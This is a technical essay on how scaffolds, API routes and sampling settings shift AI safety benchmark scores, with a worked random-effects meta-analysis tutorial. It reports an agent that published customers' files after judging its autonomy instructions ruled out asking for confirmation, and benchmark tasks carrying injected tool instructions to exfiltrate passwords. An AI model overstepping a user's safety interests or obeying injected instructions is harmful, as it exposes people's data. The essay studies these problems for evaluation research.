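Six models answered 2,617 items directly and through each scaffold. The items came from BBQ (800), a sycophancy test (500), the refusal benchmark of harmless and unsafe requests (500) and TruthfulQA (817), which tests for common misconceptions. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis. After exclusions, 60,112 of the 62,808 records remained.

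With direct calls, 75.9% of responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating an effect as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

The small average for the multi-agent scaffold combines large effects in opposite directions. The scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but on BBQ items where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were responsible. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only their instructions. A strict review for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, because models more often chose "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. A strict review for misconceptions raised all six TruthfulQA scores.

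The average for map-reduce also depends on the mix of benchmarks. The scaffold lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and BBQ scores by about 8, barely changed sycophancy scores, and raised the refusal score by 8.4. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would shrink the overall loss from 7.3 points to about 5. The gain on the refusal benchmark is also mixed. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe requests, down from 94.4%.

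### A pooled change of 0.4 points

On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change with map-reduce | Multi-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 50.2 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 45.5 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
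| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 | 36.0 | 34.1 |

*Non-sycophantic responses in per cent, and the change in percentage points, from Gringras's experiment.*

Mistral's change was closest to the average. The changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 were far from it in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. With about 500 items per score, chance could explain a change of up to about six points, which is enough for the three smaller changes but not for those of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The standard deviation of the five changes is about 13 points, roughly thirty times the pooled change.

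A company using Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would get sycophantic answers to 68% of such questions, instead of the 51% it would get with direct calls. Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic model with direct calls but came third with map-reduce, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral. An analyst who reported only the average would miss these changes and conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

### Where the answer options went

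Gringras logged 723 map-reduce calls from three models to find out what each call received. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that asked a model to split up an item (many items had no options to begin with). They appeared in none of the 150 first sub-calls, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. They reappeared in 75 of the 150 final calls, but by then the model had written its partial answers without them.

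Gringras then added the options to every sub-call, with an instruction to consider them, and retested five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
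| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

*Safe responses out of 200, from Gringras's experiment.*

Opus 4.6 lost 32 safe responses with map-reduce and regained 29 when the options were restored, a recovery rate of 91%. The other models' recovery rates are less certain than they look, and GPT-5.2's has a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 67%. The added instruction may also have helped, so the options may not explain all of the recovery.

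Two other comparisons support the explanation. Asking five models to reason at length, without splitting the question, changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same 200 items. Longer reasoning alone therefore does not cause the loss. Gringras also tested DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items with LangChain, a framework for building agents. Its map-reduce chain includes the original question in every sub-call. The score fell by 4 points with this chain and by 28 with Gringras's own version. Grouping runs by the label "map-reduce" would combine these two results.

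The test that restored the options covered only BBQ and TruthfulQA, so it does not explain the sycophancy results. A more likely factor is how often the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinion. When they did, 74.6% of answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus 4.6 repeated such details in half of its items and Llama 4 in a quarter, so map-reduce may have hidden the user's opinion from Llama 4 more often. This analysis was exploratory. The models wrote their own sub-questions, and the items that led a model to mention the user's politics may also be the ones that invite agreement.

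### Coding agents in five scaffolds

An agent that edits files and runs commands can cause harm directly. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 212 programming tasks that each contain a hazard, such as a tool description with an instruction to send out passwords. Automatic checks of files, databases and server logs determined whether harm occurred, so the scores did not depend on a judge. The models ran in up to five scaffolds, which the paper calls harnesses.

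A task counted as harmful if any of four runs caused harm. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of each task and scored a model only on tasks whose harmless version it completed in all four runs. This prevents a model from looking safe merely because it cannot do the work.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
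| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | – | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 |

*Share of tasks that ended in harm, in per cent, for seven of the 11 models, from Feng and colleagues.*

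GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 94% to 97% of the matching harmless tasks in every scaffold. Qwen3.8-Max was safer than Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent and Pi but less safe in Claude Code and OpenCode.

The scaffold's instructions may explain some of the harm. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to make internal files downloadable without a login. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. These instructions can't fully explain GLM-5.3's result, because Kimi-K3's overall rate was only slightly higher in Codex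 than elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. They compared results for the same task across the three scaffolds that all the models shared, and found that whether it ended in harm varied more for the nine stronger models. They give no figure for this, and the overall harm rates show a different pattern. Across those scaffolds, the rates of the two weaker models varied by 8.3 and 11.4 points, while the median for the stronger models was 5.0. Both results could hold if changing the scaffold makes some tasks harmful and others safe, so that the total changes little. The weaker group also has only two models, both Qwen3.5, and they caused harm on more than 80% of tasks in every scaffold, which leaves few tasks that could vary.

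Epoch AI considers weaker models the most affected by scaffolds on tests of ability. It reports that changing the scaffold changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model whose ability scores are stable across scaffolds may still have harm rates that vary.

### When missing work counts as unsafe

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found much smaller average differences between scaffolds. They tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and made 84,600 attempts. Their five scaffolds included OpenClaw, which some of the researchers maintain. For most tasks, a judge model checked the result against a list of correctness and safety criteria. Across the 18 models that ran in every scaffold, the average share of attempts that failed a safety criterion ranged from 16.1%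 in Codex to 18.1% in Claude Code.

As in Gringras's experiment, the averages conceal large differences for individual models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 10.3% of attempts in Pi and Codex, but in 26.0% in Claude Code. It failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code attempts, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that there was no finished work to grade. Without those attempts, its failure rate in Claude Code would be roughly 9%, slightly below its rates in Pi and Codex. The high figure therefore seems to reflect missing output more than risky behaviour.

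ShellBench counts missing output as unsafe because some of its safety criteria require the agent to do something, such as mark a confidential file for exclusion. V3AST-Bench counts a run as safe if it stops early without causing harm. A scaffold that crashes often could therefore look dangerous on ShellBench and safe on V3AST-Bench, unless the crashes also affected the harmless twins.

ShellBench's safety failures also depend on an imperfect judge. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. A two-point difference between scaffolds could come from such errors.

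### Which model answered, and through which service

Testers can't always be sure that they reached the model they asked for. When Gringras checked the records, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro (500 items, each asked directly and through three scaffolds). Gringras excluded these records, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

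The route to a model can also impose limits. Gringras reached Gemini 3 Pro partly through two Google services and partly through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. Multiple-choice responses through OpenRouter had a limit of 1,024 tokens. The parser found no answer in 3.0% of them, compared with 0.6% through each Google service. ReAct responses on BBQ were the most likely to approach the limit. Because the main analysis counted unparsed responses as unsafe, the limit probably made ReAct look worse. Without Gemini, ReAct's average effect was −0.4 points instead of −0.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

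Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with the other settings held constant, and found score differences for every model. The causes included low output limits, rejected requests, empty responses and timeouts. Amazon's hosting service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same there at all three levels of reasoning effort. Hosts had more trouble with a newly released model than with an established one. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers, which it avoids in its published results, so the experiment shows how much the scores could mislead a tester who did not check for errors.

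Such errors can raise or lower scores on a safety benchmark. A blank response to a BBQ item usually counts as a failure, but a judge that looks for harmful content would probably mark a blank response to a harmful request as safe. The same faulty host could therefore make a model look both more biased and less likely to comply with harmful requests.

Some scaffolds discard part of what a model sends back. OpenAI's models return an encrypted record of their reasoning, which the scaffold must include in the next request for the model to continue from it. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, the scaffold returned none of the 12 encrypted records they checked, and they left that combination out of their benchmark. Koc and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Claude Code, and all five had their lowest pass rates there. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, passed 55.4% of attempts in Claude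 Code and 62.4% to 65.3% in the other scaffolds. Lost reasoning may be the cause, although the two studies used different versions of Claude Code.

### The same model in a chatbot

Most people use a model through a chatbot website, whereas testers usually send requests through an API, the developer's interface for software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, repeated each prompt five times and scored all the responses the same way. To limit other differences, they sent each item to both interfaces within seconds of each other, started a new chat each time, and turned off memory and personalisation.

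Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through the chatbots. Repeated API responses also agreed slightly more often on whether the item was right or wrong (96.9%, against 94.8% for the chatbots).

The largest gap between API and chatbot scores was on a sycophancy test. It uses pairs of posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, with the moral situation reversed in the second post. A model is sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chatbot, and one Gemini version scored 19.0 points better. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

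Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Chatbots add hidden instructions to each conversation, so the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these to the API requests. The API responses then became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average gap in scores only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average. The instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies also do not reveal exactly which model answers in the chatbot, so part of the gap could come from a difference between models.

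When results are pooled, a chatbot is like a scaffold. A claim about what ChatGPT's users experience requires scores from ChatGPT, because API scores measure something different. For a claim about the model in general, ChatGPT and the API are two conditions for testing the model, but only if both use the same model, which outsiders cannot confirm.

### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature seems to matter less than the scaffold or the route when a test scores single responses. Wang and colleagues varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. None of the eight combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant change in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of the eight combinations, with a range of 2.2 points. These were short questions with fixed answers, so the result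 may not extend to agents or to free-form harmful requests. Temperature matters more when a test counts any success in many tries, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2.

Testers cannot set the temperature on some models. Gringras used a temperature of 0 wherever possible, but GPT-5.2 has no such setting. Leaving that model out changed the effect of map-reduce only from −7.3 to −7.4 points.

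With agents, the settings often change with the scaffold. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Mini-SWE-agent ran GLM-5.3 at a temperature of 0, while the other four scaffolds left the temperature to the host. Claude Code requested a high reasoning effort, Pi did not specify one, and the limits on response length ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens. The 49-point range in GLM-5.3's harm rate therefore reflects the combined effect of prompts, tools and settings. When the researchers switched on reasoning for Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23%, but the temperature also changed. To separate these effects, a tester would have to fix the settings in every scaffold, but the scaffolds would then no longer run as they do for their users.

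### A rerun of HELM tests

Reusing old scores is also difficult because the service that produced them may have changed. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. They could not compare any items on the product-matching benchmark because a software update had changed which items were selected. On a benchmark of factual knowledge, about 92% of item scores agreed, and random variation in the responses could explain the disagreements.

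On an artificial reasoning benchmark, all of the official responses from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, the same model gave actual responses and earned a low score above zero. The official zero looks plausible for a weak model, and only the stored responses show that the model's answers never reached the scorer. An analyst who had only the two averages might have treated the gap as ordinary variation between harnesses and pooled them, when the right step was to discard the official score.

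## Random-effects pooling, step by step

After an analyst discards faulty runs and sets aside those that measure a different quantity, the remaining scores may still differ. Medical researchers usually combine such results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates the average and how widely the results vary around it.

In an invented example, five harnesses each run the same 500 items on one model. They score 92%, 88%, 81%, 90% and 74% of its responses as safe, an unweighted average of 85%. The harnesses differ only in conditions such as prompt wording, so the scores are candidates for pooling.

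### Two models of the same five scores

The true rate under a harness is the safe rate it would report with an unlimited supply of similar items. The common-effect model, also known as the fixed-effect model, assumes that all five harnesses have the same true rate and that the scores differ only by chance. The random-effects model gives each harness its own true rate and assumes that these rates follow a distribution, usually a normal one. In symbols, the score y from one harness is

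y = μ + δ + e,

where μ is the mean of the distribution, δ is the harness's own deviation from that mean, and e is the chance error from testing a limited number of items. The variance of δ is τ². The common-effect model sets every δ to zero.

*Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986) made the random-effects model practical with a short formula for τ². The paper examined eight published reviews of medical trials. Most of the reviews had averaged the results without checking whether the treatment effect was the same across trials. In five of the nine sets of trials in those reviews, the effects varied by more than chance would explain.

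### From percentages to log-odds

Percentages are awkward to pool because they cannot go above 100. If an analyst pooled the five scores as raw percentages, one of the intervals below would extend to 108%. Analysts therefore often convert each rate p to log-odds:

y = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The first harness scored 460 responses as safe and 40 as unsafe. The odds are 460/40, or 11.5, and the natural logarithm of 11.5 is 2.44. The variance of y due to chance is

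v = 1/(number safe) + 1/(number unsafe),

which is 1/460 + 1/40, or 0.027. At the end, the analyst converts the pooled log-odds back to a percentage with p = e^y / (1 + e^y).

| Harness | Safe rate | Log-odds (y) | Variance (v) | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2.44 | 0.027 | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| B | 88% | 1.99 | 0.019 | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| C | 81% | 1.45 | 0.013 | 25.0% | 20.3% |
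| D | 90% | 2.20 | 0.022 | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| E | 74% | 1.05 | 0.010 | 31.3% | 20.5% |

*The invented example. Weights are shares of the total and may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

### The common-effect estimate

Both models use inverse-variance weights, which give more influence to more precise scores. Under the common-effect model, the weight of each run is w = 1/v. With Σ for the sum over the five runs, the pooled log-odds is

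M = Σwy / Σw = 506.2 / 307.8 = 1.645,

which converts to 83.8%. The standard error of M is 1/√Σw, or 0.057. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 82.2% to 85.3%.

If the five harnesses had a single true rate, it would probably lie in that interval. However, none of the five scores does.

The choice of scale also affects the result. On the log-odds scale, harness E gets 2.6 times the weight of harness A, although both used 500 items. On the raw percentage scale, the scores closest to 100% get the most weight, a known problem with pooling proportions. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* (Barker, Migliavaca and colleagues, 2021) explains it. The common-effect estimate from raw percentages is 87.1%, with an interval of 85.8% to 88.4%, which does not overlap with the first interval. If the harnesses shared one true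 rate, the two scales would give nearly the same answer.

### Q and I²

The statistic Q measures how far the scores are from the common-effect estimate, relative to chance:

Q = Σw(y − M)².

In the example, Q is about 81, with 34 from harness E and 23 from harness A. If all k runs had the same true rate, Q would average k − 1, which is 4 here, and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the differences.

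Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson introduced a related statistic, I², in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002). It is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between the runs:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = (81 − 4) / 81 ≈ 95%.

If the result is negative, analysts set it to zero. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues suggest that a value below 40% might not be important and a value above 75% is considerable, but they warn that such thresholds can mislead.

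I² compares τ² with a typical chance variance, s², and is approximately τ² / (τ² + s²), so it does not measure how large the differences between harnesses are. As the number of items grows, s² shrinks towards zero and I² rises towards 100%, even if the harnesses barely differ. Suppose the true rates cluster around 86% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. I² would be about 29% with 500 items per run, 81% with 5,000 and 98% with 50,000. That 98% is higher than the 95% for the five invented harnesses, whose scores are up to 18 points apart.

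*Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this by taking 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks and simulating them with more patients but the same underlying variation. With 64 times as many patients, I² rose from 19% to 96%, while the estimate of τ² changed only from 0.018 to 0.028.

### τ² and the random-effects estimate

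DerSimonian and Laird's formula estimates τ² from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 76.9 / 238.4 ≈ 0.32.

The denominator converts the excess to the log-odds scale. As with I², a negative result is set to zero. The square root of the result, τ = 0.57, is the estimated standard deviation of the harnesses' true log-odds.

The analyst then adds τ² to each run's chance variance, v, and recalculates the weights as 1/(v + τ²). Because τ² is more than ten times the largest v, the five weights are almost equal. The new pooled log-odds is 1.817, with a standard error of 0.26. This converts to 86.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.7% to 91.1%.

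The estimate is higher than the common-effect one mainly because harness E's weight fell from 31% to about 20%. The 86.0% figure is the estimated median true rate across all such harnesses. The mean would be about 85%, because low rates are further from the median in percentage points than high ones.

With so much heterogeneity, adding items barely narrows the interval. Even with unlimited items per harness, and τ² unchanged, it would still run from about 78.9% to 91.0%. Adding harnesses would narrow it much further. Because the weights are nearly equal, a run with 100 items would count 80% as much as one with 5,000, compared with 2% under the common-effect model.

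The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the centre of the distribution, but readers often mistake it for the spread. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates the difference with two sets of trials that gave exactly the same pooled estimate and confidence interval. One set had eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with no measurable heterogeneity. The other had 80 invented trials with widely varying results. Similarly, if 80 harnesses varied as much as the five in the example, the confidence interval would be about 84% to 87%, but most true rates would still lie between 67% and 95%.

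### Predicting a sixth harness

A prediction interval estimates where the true rate would fall under a new, similar harness. It combines the spread of the harnesses with the uncertainty about their centre:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the random-effects estimate M. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, which allows for τ² being an estimate. It is larger when there are fewer runs. Higgins and colleagues proposed k − 2 degrees of freedom, here 3, which makes t equal to 3.18. The calculation is

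1.817 ± 3.18 × √(0.323 + 0.068) = 1.817 ± 1.99,

and the interval is about 46% to 98%. These five runs therefore give very little idea of what a sixth harness would report. If a regulator required a safe rate of 80%, the pooled 86.0% would not show that the model would pass in another harness.

A prediction interval can change the conclusion of a medical review too. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug improved scores on a depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest of the paper's prediction intervals ran from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.94.

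Analysts disagree on the multiplier. Deeks and colleagues now give the formula with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which would make the example's interval 52% to 97%. The widely used program metafor defaults to 1.96, from the normal distribution, which would give 64% to 95%. Higgins and colleagues call k − 2 a compromise, and Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. A published prediction interval should therefore state the method used.

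### Estimating the spread from five runs

Five runs are too few to estimate a variance precisely. A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval for τ² of about 0.10 to 2.7. If the centre were exactly 86% and τ² were 0.10, 95% of harnesses would have true rates between 77% and 92%. If τ² were 2.7, the range would be 20% to 99%.

Different formulas for τ² can also give different estimates. A worked example on the website of The metafor Package applies eleven of them to one set of medical data. The estimates of τ range from 0.002 to 0.46, and the pooled effect roughly doubles across that range. The choice of formula matters less in the five-harness example, where a common alternative, the Paule–Mandel method, gives a τ² of 0.31 instead of 0.32. This agreement doesn't show that the estimate is precise, because both formulas use the same five scores.

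The confidence interval of 78.7% to 91.1% leaves out this uncertainty because its formula treats τ² as known. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment makes two changes. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the scores,

SE² = Σw*(y − M)² / ((k − 1) × Σw*),

where w* is the random-effects weight 1/(v + τ²), and it replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the standard error hardly changes, from 0.26 to 0.25, but the multiplier rises to 2.78. The adjusted confidence interval is 75.2% to 92.6%.

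The adjustment suits this example well. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) note in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* that it performs better than the standard method when studies are similar in size, and all five runs here have 500 items. Deeks and colleagues prefer it for a case with five studies and some heterogeneity. With only two runs, however, the multiplier would be 12.71, and the interval would usually be too wide to be useful.

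No similar correction makes prediction intervals reliable with so few runs. Mátrai and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses in which they knew the true distribution. One method's 95% intervals covered close to 95% of the true effects on average. But with five studies and high heterogeneity, about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Mátrai and colleagues advise against publishing a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, while Deeks and colleagues encourage publishing one for about five or more. The example's interval of 46% to 98% is probably too wide, but it could be too narrow, and five scores aren't enough to tell which.

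For small sets of studies, Higgins and colleagues suggest a Bayesian analysis with a starting assumption about τ² based on similar meta-analyses. For harnesses, that assumption could come from experiments that ran many models through several harnesses. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) applies a Bayesian model of this general type to AI benchmarks, but to combine tasks rather than harnesses.

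### Who happened to publish

DerSimonian and Laird treat the trials in a review as a sample from a population of possible trials. Harnesses are not a random sample of possible harnesses, because programmers copy code from one another and testers choose whatever is popular or convenient.

The pooled average depends on how many testers use each harness. Suppose three more testers publish scores for the same model, all using harness D, and each gets 90%. The random-effects estimate rises from 86.0% to 87.6%, and its confidence interval narrows to 83.0% to 91.1%, although the new scores contain no information about any other harness. If the three had used harness E and each got 74%, the estimate would have been 82.1%. An analyst can limit this effect by counting each harness once, but would have to decide whether two versions of the same code are one harness or two.

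Higgins and colleagues argue that the model requires the analyst to judge, before seeing the results, that the true effects may differ but that there is no reason to expect any particular one to be higher. It does not require random sampling. This condition often doesn't hold for harnesses. For example, an analyst who knows that harness E counts unparsed responses as unsafe would expect it to give a low score. If enough runs had such a recorded feature, a regression could estimate its effect.

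The random-effects model also does not separate real differences in behaviour, such as those a different prompt may cause, from measurement errors, such as those caused by a faulty parser. Deeks and colleagues point out that the random-effects average is correct only if errors in the two directions balance, which they consider unlikely. If parsers mostly fail by marking safe answers as unsafe, the average will be too low however many harnesses the analyst adds. Higgins and colleagues quote the statistician David Cox, who wrote that assuming systematic errors average out to zero "deserves extreme caution".

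### Whether to pool at all

Statisticians disagree about whether to publish an average when heterogeneity is high. Deeks and colleagues list leaving out the meta-analysis as an option, especially if the direction of the effect varies between studies. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, did not pool percentages if the prediction interval was wider than 10%. Its simple formula, the estimate plus or minus two τ, would give 66% to 95% for the five harnesses, a width of 29 points, so its limit would rule out pooling these scores. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Risk Factors of Dog Bites in Pediatric Populations*, a plan for a review of dog bites in children, rules out pooling if heterogeneity remains extreme and unexplained, and would instead plot each study's result without an average.

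Rücker and colleagues object to decisions based on I². They would pool studies despite a high I² if the differences were too small to matter in practice, and they suggest setting a limit on τ² in advance. For example, a regulator might accept harnesses whose true rates mostly fall within three percentage points of 86%, which corresponds to a τ² limit of about 0.016. The harnesses with a standard deviation of one point would pass, with a τ² of 0.007, even though 50,000 items per run would raise their I² to 98%. The five invented harnesses would fail because their τ² is twenty times the limit.

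An average can be useful even when differences are large, if the question is about an average. Barker and colleagues give the example of estimating a disease's global burden from local studies, although that figure may be of little use to a doctor in one place. A safety researcher might likewise want the typical safe rate across the harnesses in common use. The analyst would then need to list those harnesses and weight each one by, for example, its share of published results rather than its number of items.

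Most users of the five scores would find a range more helpful, such as "74% to 92% across five harnesses", with the score for each named harness. A buyer could look for the harness most like the intended product, and a regulator with an 80% threshold would see that the model fails in one of the five. The pooled interval of 78.7% to 91.1% doesn't show that failure. A range also doesn't require estimating τ² or assuming a normal distribution, and it would stay the same if three more testers got 90% with harness D.

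The true rate under a new harness could easily lie outside the range of 74% to 92%. If a sixth harness is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a one-in-three chance of scoring the highest or the lowest of the six. The range can widen but not narrow as testers add harnesses, so a model tested in twenty harnesses may look less consistent than one tested in three. Both ends of the range also include chance error, about four points either way for the 74% and two for the 92%.

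The case for pooling is stronger when the aim is to measure a change. Suppose the developer updates the model and the same five harnesses now give 94%, 91%, 85%, 92.5% and 80%. The gains range from 2 to 6 percentage points, but the odds of a safe response rise by a similar proportion in every harness, between 33% and 41%. Q is far below 4, so the estimate of τ² is zero, and the fixed-effect and random-effects models both give a pooled rise of 37%. The confidence interval is 16% to 62% if the analyst treats all the runs as independent, which is only an approximation because they share items. If the old version scored 80% in a harness, a 37% rise in the odds would bring the score to about 85%.

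DerSimonian and Laird preferred differences in percentages because they are easier to understand. Deeks and colleagues generally advise pooling ratios, which tend to vary less between studies, and then converting the result to percentages.

The change in score from one model to another can differ between scaffolds, even in direction. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.1 in one scaffold and lower in the other, so an analyst should report those two changes separately instead of averaging them.

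## Shared test items and the variance due to each condition

A random-effects analysis treats the chance errors of different runs as independent. That assumption suits drug trials, which recruit different patients, but the five hypothetical harnesses all tested the same model on the same 500 items. If those items happen to be unusually easy to answer safely, all five scores will be too high, and averaging them will not remove the error.

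### What extra runs add

Suppose k scores each have a chance variance of s², and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of r. The variance of their mean is

(s² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If r is 0, this is s²/k, the usual formula for independent scores. If r is 1, it is s², so the extra runs don't reduce the variance.

For a safe rate of 86% on 500 items, s² is 0.86 × 0.14 / 500, which gives one score a standard error of 1.55 percentage points. The mean of five independent scores would have a standard error of 0.7 points. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the standard error of the mean is 1.3 points, and the five runs provide about as much information as one and a half independent runs. Adding more harnesses without adding new items would not reduce the standard error below 1.2 points.

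Shared items also affect the estimate of τ², the variance between harnesses. An error that raises all the scores together does not spread them apart, so chance makes the scores differ less than the standard formula assumes. For five harnesses with the same true rate, Q would average 4 with independent errors but only 1.6 with a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who compares Q with 4 could miss small but real differences between harnesses. In the five-harness example, the true differences are so large that the correction only raises the estimate of τ² from 0.32 to 0.33 and the standard error of the pooled log-odds from 0.26 to about 0.28.

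For a claim about the 500 items alone, the only chance error is the randomness in the model's responses, which is separate for each run, so none of this applies. NIST points out that the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the item scores, is too large for such a claim, though it is valid for a claim about similar questions in general.

### Why shared items help comparisons

When an analyst subtracts one harness's score from another's, the error they share cancels. The variance of the difference is

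2s² × (1 − r).

With separate sets of 500 items, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard error of 2.2 points. With shared items and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would be 1.4 points. A three-point gap would be within the margin of error in the first case but outside it in the second.

Suppose each harness scores 430 of the 500 responses as safe. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.6, the harnesses agree on 452 items and disagree on 48. With no correlation, they would disagree on about 120. Only the disagreements contribute to the difference between the scores, so that difference varies less by chance when there are fewer of them.

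Gringras calculated the 95% confidence interval for ReAct's effect on measured safety in the scaffold experiment in two ways. Treating the direct and ReAct responses as independent samples gives −1.7 to +0.2 points. Accounting for the shared test items narrows the interval to −1.2 to −0.2 points, which excludes zero.

Comparisons on shared items are the norm in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the statistical tool evalstats, describes comparisons of separate samples as uncommon in the field and makes no recommendation for them. But an analyst needs the results for each item to use the pairing, because two published percentages are not enough to work out how often the harnesses gave the same result.

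Runs can share base models as well as items. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many were modified or compressed versions of a few base models, so counting each as independent makes results look too precise. Some items were also still related to one another after accounting for the models' general ability and their ability on each benchmark. 500 such items can provide less information than 500 unrelated ones.

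### Generalizability theory

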